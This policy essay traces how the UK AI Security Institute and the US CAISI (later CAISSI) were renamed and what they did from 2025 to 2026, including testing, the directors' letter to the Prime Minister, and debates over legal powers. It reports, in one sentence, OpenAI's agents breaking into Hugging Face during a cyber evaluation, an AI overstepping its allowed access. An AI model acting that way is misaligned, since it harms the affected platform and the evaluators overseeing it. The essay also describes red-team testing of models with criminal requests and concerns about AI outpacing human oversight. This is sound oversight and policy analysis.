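| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | Included in Kyle's speech; "the models themselves" in the texts for Parliament | Not mentioned |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Explicitly outside the institute's focus | Not among its duties; Lutnick attacks "censorship" |
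| Foreign models | Test models from any country | Assess "adversary" systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Share test results with allies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and seek dominance of international standards |

The two bodies would therefore do much of the same testing. Both would check whether models could help with weapons or cyber-attacks, and both would depend on voluntary cooperation from companies. Their difference over loss of control matters because CAISI's "demonstrable" standard is hard to apply to a danger that researchers mostly study before it happens. CAISI could examine a Chinese model for covert malicious behaviour, but its list of duties did not mention testing whether an American model might resist its developers. CAISI was also to defend American companies against other countries' rules, a job no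 British minister had given AISI.

Commentators split over the American change much as they had over the British one. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, thought it marked a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of duties supports MacKenzie's view that the testing continues, but Carvao is more persuasive about the purpose, since a body that must both evaluate American models and represent American interests abroad has a reason to want those models to do well.

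Hashim's forecast was about half right by then. A second government had dropped "safety" within four months, but it had not adopted "security", and nothing in the Commerce Department's statement suggests that it was copying Britain. The adoption of "security" came closer in June 2026, when the House science committee voted unanimously for another bill by Obernolte. It would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials as Britain had. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it.

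### From CAISI to CAISSI

The next renaming came from the White House. On 29 September 2026 the administration unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump had directed the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. There is little doubt that the stated remit stayed the same this time, because the duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI".

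The American centre's circumstances had changed much more. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

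The White House has also drawn the centre closer. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being nearer the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

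Outsiders have had less to judge the centre by. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In late November the newest assessment featured on its website was still of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Some of the centre's work is still public. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

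## What the institute has done under its new name, 2025 to 2026

Kyle had promised that the institute's work would not change, while its critics expected it to lose interest in social harms, loss of control, or both. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, is the best single document for checking these predictions. It divides the institute's work on particular risks into six domains, all of which had some precedent in its work before February 2025.

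| Domain | What it covers | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI to carry out or support cyber-attacks | Test results published in May 2024 |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks | Chemistry and biology results published in May 2024 |
| Criminal misuse | People using AI to support a range of other crimes | Part of the societal impacts team's job by October 2024 |
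| Autonomous systems | Misuse that escalates out of control, or systems that do harm without meaningful human oversight | Test results published in May 2024 |
| Societal resilience | Risks that emerge as the economy and society adopt AI widely | Grants for research on AI in places such as hospitals and banks |
| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people | A poll on human-like chatbots in March 2024 |

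Bias is not one of the agenda's six risk areas. The old careers study could arguably fit under societal resilience, which includes the way AI interacts with "economic and societal structures". But the institute says it chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and careers advice for teenagers is unlikely to meet that standard. Bias had already disappeared from the institute's stated priorities by October 2024, so the agenda made an existing change official.

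The institute continued to do social research after the renaming. It has published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Like the 2024 poll, which covered a similar subject, RealityTest has little to do with counter-terrorism. The institute still studies how AI affects people's beliefs, but whether AI treats some people worse than others is no longer a separate topic in its work.

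The institute has also been more open about its test results than Kyle's Munich speech suggested. It published a comparison of the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of its model testing for the public. However, its research agenda withholds all detail on dual-use science.

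### The criminal misuse team

The team that ministers announced in February 2025 starts by working with the Home Office, national security officials and the police to identify how criminals might plausibly use AI to harm people in Britain. It looks for crimes in which a model would help significantly more than the internet or the dark web already does. The institute says it is uncertain which kinds of crime AI is most likely to increase.

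The next step is to find out whether models will help. The institute and its government partners wrote a set of requests for technical assistance with crime. Some were openly harmful, such as asking how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Others were "dual-use" requests, which an innocent person might also make. The researchers reworded or repeated the requests to make a much larger set and gave them to various models. Another language model graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. If a model gives many substantial replies, its developer has not trained it well enough to refuse. The team reports these gaps to developers.

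The institute acknowledges that these tests use only text, measure only whether a model complies, and allow only one request and one reply. A substantial reply might be no more useful than a search engine, and a model that refuses at first might give in when the user persists. The team planned to test usefulness by setting longer tasks and comparing the models' help with what people could manage using internet search. It also wanted to test audio, images and video, which matter for scams that rely on impersonation, and to study real criminal requests with AI companies and the police.

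The agenda gives no scores for this work. It shows that the team exists and has a sensible method, but not whether models have become less helpful to criminals.

Child sexual abuse images, the team's first announced subject, were less prominent in the agenda than in the ministers' publicity. The institute called them an "emerging area" and said it was exploring ways to help, with both proprietary and open-source models. Making such an image is a crime in Britain, so researchers cannot simply ask a model for one and grade the result. In November 2025 the government proposed changing the law to let authorised testers check whether models can produce this material.

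### Loss of control

The research agenda shows that the institute kept working on loss of control. The autonomous systems team studies whether the controls on frontier models are strong enough for what the models can do. The institute says it does this work because models may increasingly be able to cause "catastrophic harms" on their own.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The project started with about £15 million, compared with £8.5 million for the earlier Systemic Safety Grants. This larger fund makes it unlikely that the institute was quietly abandoning the subject.

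The institute has also published research on human oversight. In May 2026 it examined how well today's methods of overseeing AI would hold up as models improve, and how they might weaken. Its *Technical primer*, of 30 November 2026, explains a related worry, that AI could speed up its own development and leave too little time to assess the risks and test safeguards. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas for the next models. Better models can do more of this research, which may produce better models still. Researchers would call the process recursive self-improvement if it needed no people at all. For now people still set the priorities and judge the results, and the institute says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

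### Money, staff and leaders

The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, according to its home page. Some of that growth came before the renaming, so it is weak evidence of the new name's effect, but it rules out the idea that ministers renamed the institute to shrink it.

The institute's budget is harder to establish. The taskforce's original £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget. ABC News's comparison with the American centre implies the British institute now has about $80 million a year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the new money also has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The office does not give the institute's share.

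Most of the people who explained the change in 2025 have left the posts they held then. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as Technology Secretary in September 2025. In April 2026, she and the security minister wrote to business leaders about AI-assisted attacks (Kendall and Jarvis, in *AI cyber threats*). Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and the government broke up DSIT the same month. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's website still describes it as part of DSIT.

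Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. She had therefore helped both to run the government's tests of AI and to promote AI's growth. The two jobs can conflict, although her presence in Downing Street probably made it easier for the institute's warnings to reach the Prime Minister.

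Hogarth was chair at the time of the renaming. The Cabinet Office did not say in its announcement who chairs the institute now. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the directors, the position Ilott held in 2024. De Zoete was in post by 7 September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, wrote to him to press for an urgent meeting. The MPs had asked for one in July, and the institute confirmed it only that week. The institute also changed departments in July, which may account for some of the delay.

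### The letter to the Prime Minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the directors wrote on 29 November 2026, warned about the pace of AI development. The government published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), and that afternoon Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister.

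In the first, the directors said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

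The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted another passage of the letter, in which the directors said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributed to the letter the remark that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), that remark comes after the quotation and is Burnham's own. The directors' quoted words on the subject are more cautious than the Prime Minister's.

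The letter also gave figures on cyber-attacks. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, and had found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

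The letter mentions both misuse and loss of control, as Kyle's Munich speech did. In 2025, however, the government's press release mentioned crime and left loss of control for the speech, while in 2026 the Prime Minister's Office put loss of control in the headline. Recent events gave Burnham reason to mention both. Hackers, apparently using AI, had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

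The word "safety" has also returned to official use. Burnham promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on it. In the same session he credited Rishi Sunak with founding the "AI Security Institute", which was called the AI Safety Institute until seven months after Sunak left office.

Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's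 expertise to other countries. This gives the institute a larger diplomatic role than anything Kyle announced.

### Kyle's promise of a law

The third principle is hard to put into practice because the institute still cannot require companies to show it anything. Just before the renaming, Kyle said the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory. According to the Times interview quoted by Transformer, the reporting thresholds would stay the same, so the law he had in mind would have required companies to do what they had already agreed to do.

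On 18 November 2026, twenty-one months after the renaming, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They praised the institute's work, but pointed out that it was not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would give it access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when it thought a model more dangerous than they did. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers of access, of compulsory incident reporting, and of any power to stop a company from deploying a model.

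In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. The incident worried many MPs. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in.

Later that month the voluntary system temporarily failed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Tech Policy Press) that the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert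 warns of catastrophe*). Kyle's confidence that Trump would accept compulsory testing now looks too optimistic, since the White House intervened even against voluntary testing.

A British law might not have helped much during those 17 days. The companies would have had conflicting instructions from two governments, and their models were on computers in the United States. The committee noted that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain's most obvious sanction would be to keep an untested model off its own market, but Kyle had said testing was not meant to do that. Still, a company with a legal duty to the institute would have had to explain itself to a British court or minister, and found it harder to give way quietly to the US government.

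The government made one move towards compulsion in October 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is the nearest thing yet to what Kyle promised, but he had proposed a routine duty on the top companies to submit models before release, while the clause would let ministers decide when to inspect. When the Prime Minister's Office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned hospitals, energy, water and data centres but not this power. The bill had not yet become law.

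Ministers have struggled to agree on anything broader, and Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described disagreement over how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later Narayan gave a speech whose title echoed both of the institute's names (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The plans the government announced then included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

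In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described its delicate balance between keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments and answering louder calls for regulation. There is a reasonable case for caution, because companies may tell a friendly research body things they would not tell a regulator. The committee of MPs wanted to protect this voluntary cooperation while adding legal powers. It also wanted ministers answerable to Parliament, rather than the institute, to decide which risks society should accept. One solution would be to give the enforcement powers to another body and leave the institute to do the science.

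Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers of AI, partly by building on Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, which other countries' institutes already use. It could also help set requirements for AI used in critical national infrastructure, so that an accreditation body could certify firms that met them. And it could lead research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents. This work would be useful, and the institute could do it without any company's permission. But outside firms would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, which is odd because it already runs two grant programmes.

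In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain should use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Such an agreement would avoid the problem of jurisdiction, because each government would be responsible for its own companies. American support is hard to predict. Burnham told MPs that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, but only two months earlier Trump's officials had asked the companies to keep their models from British testers.
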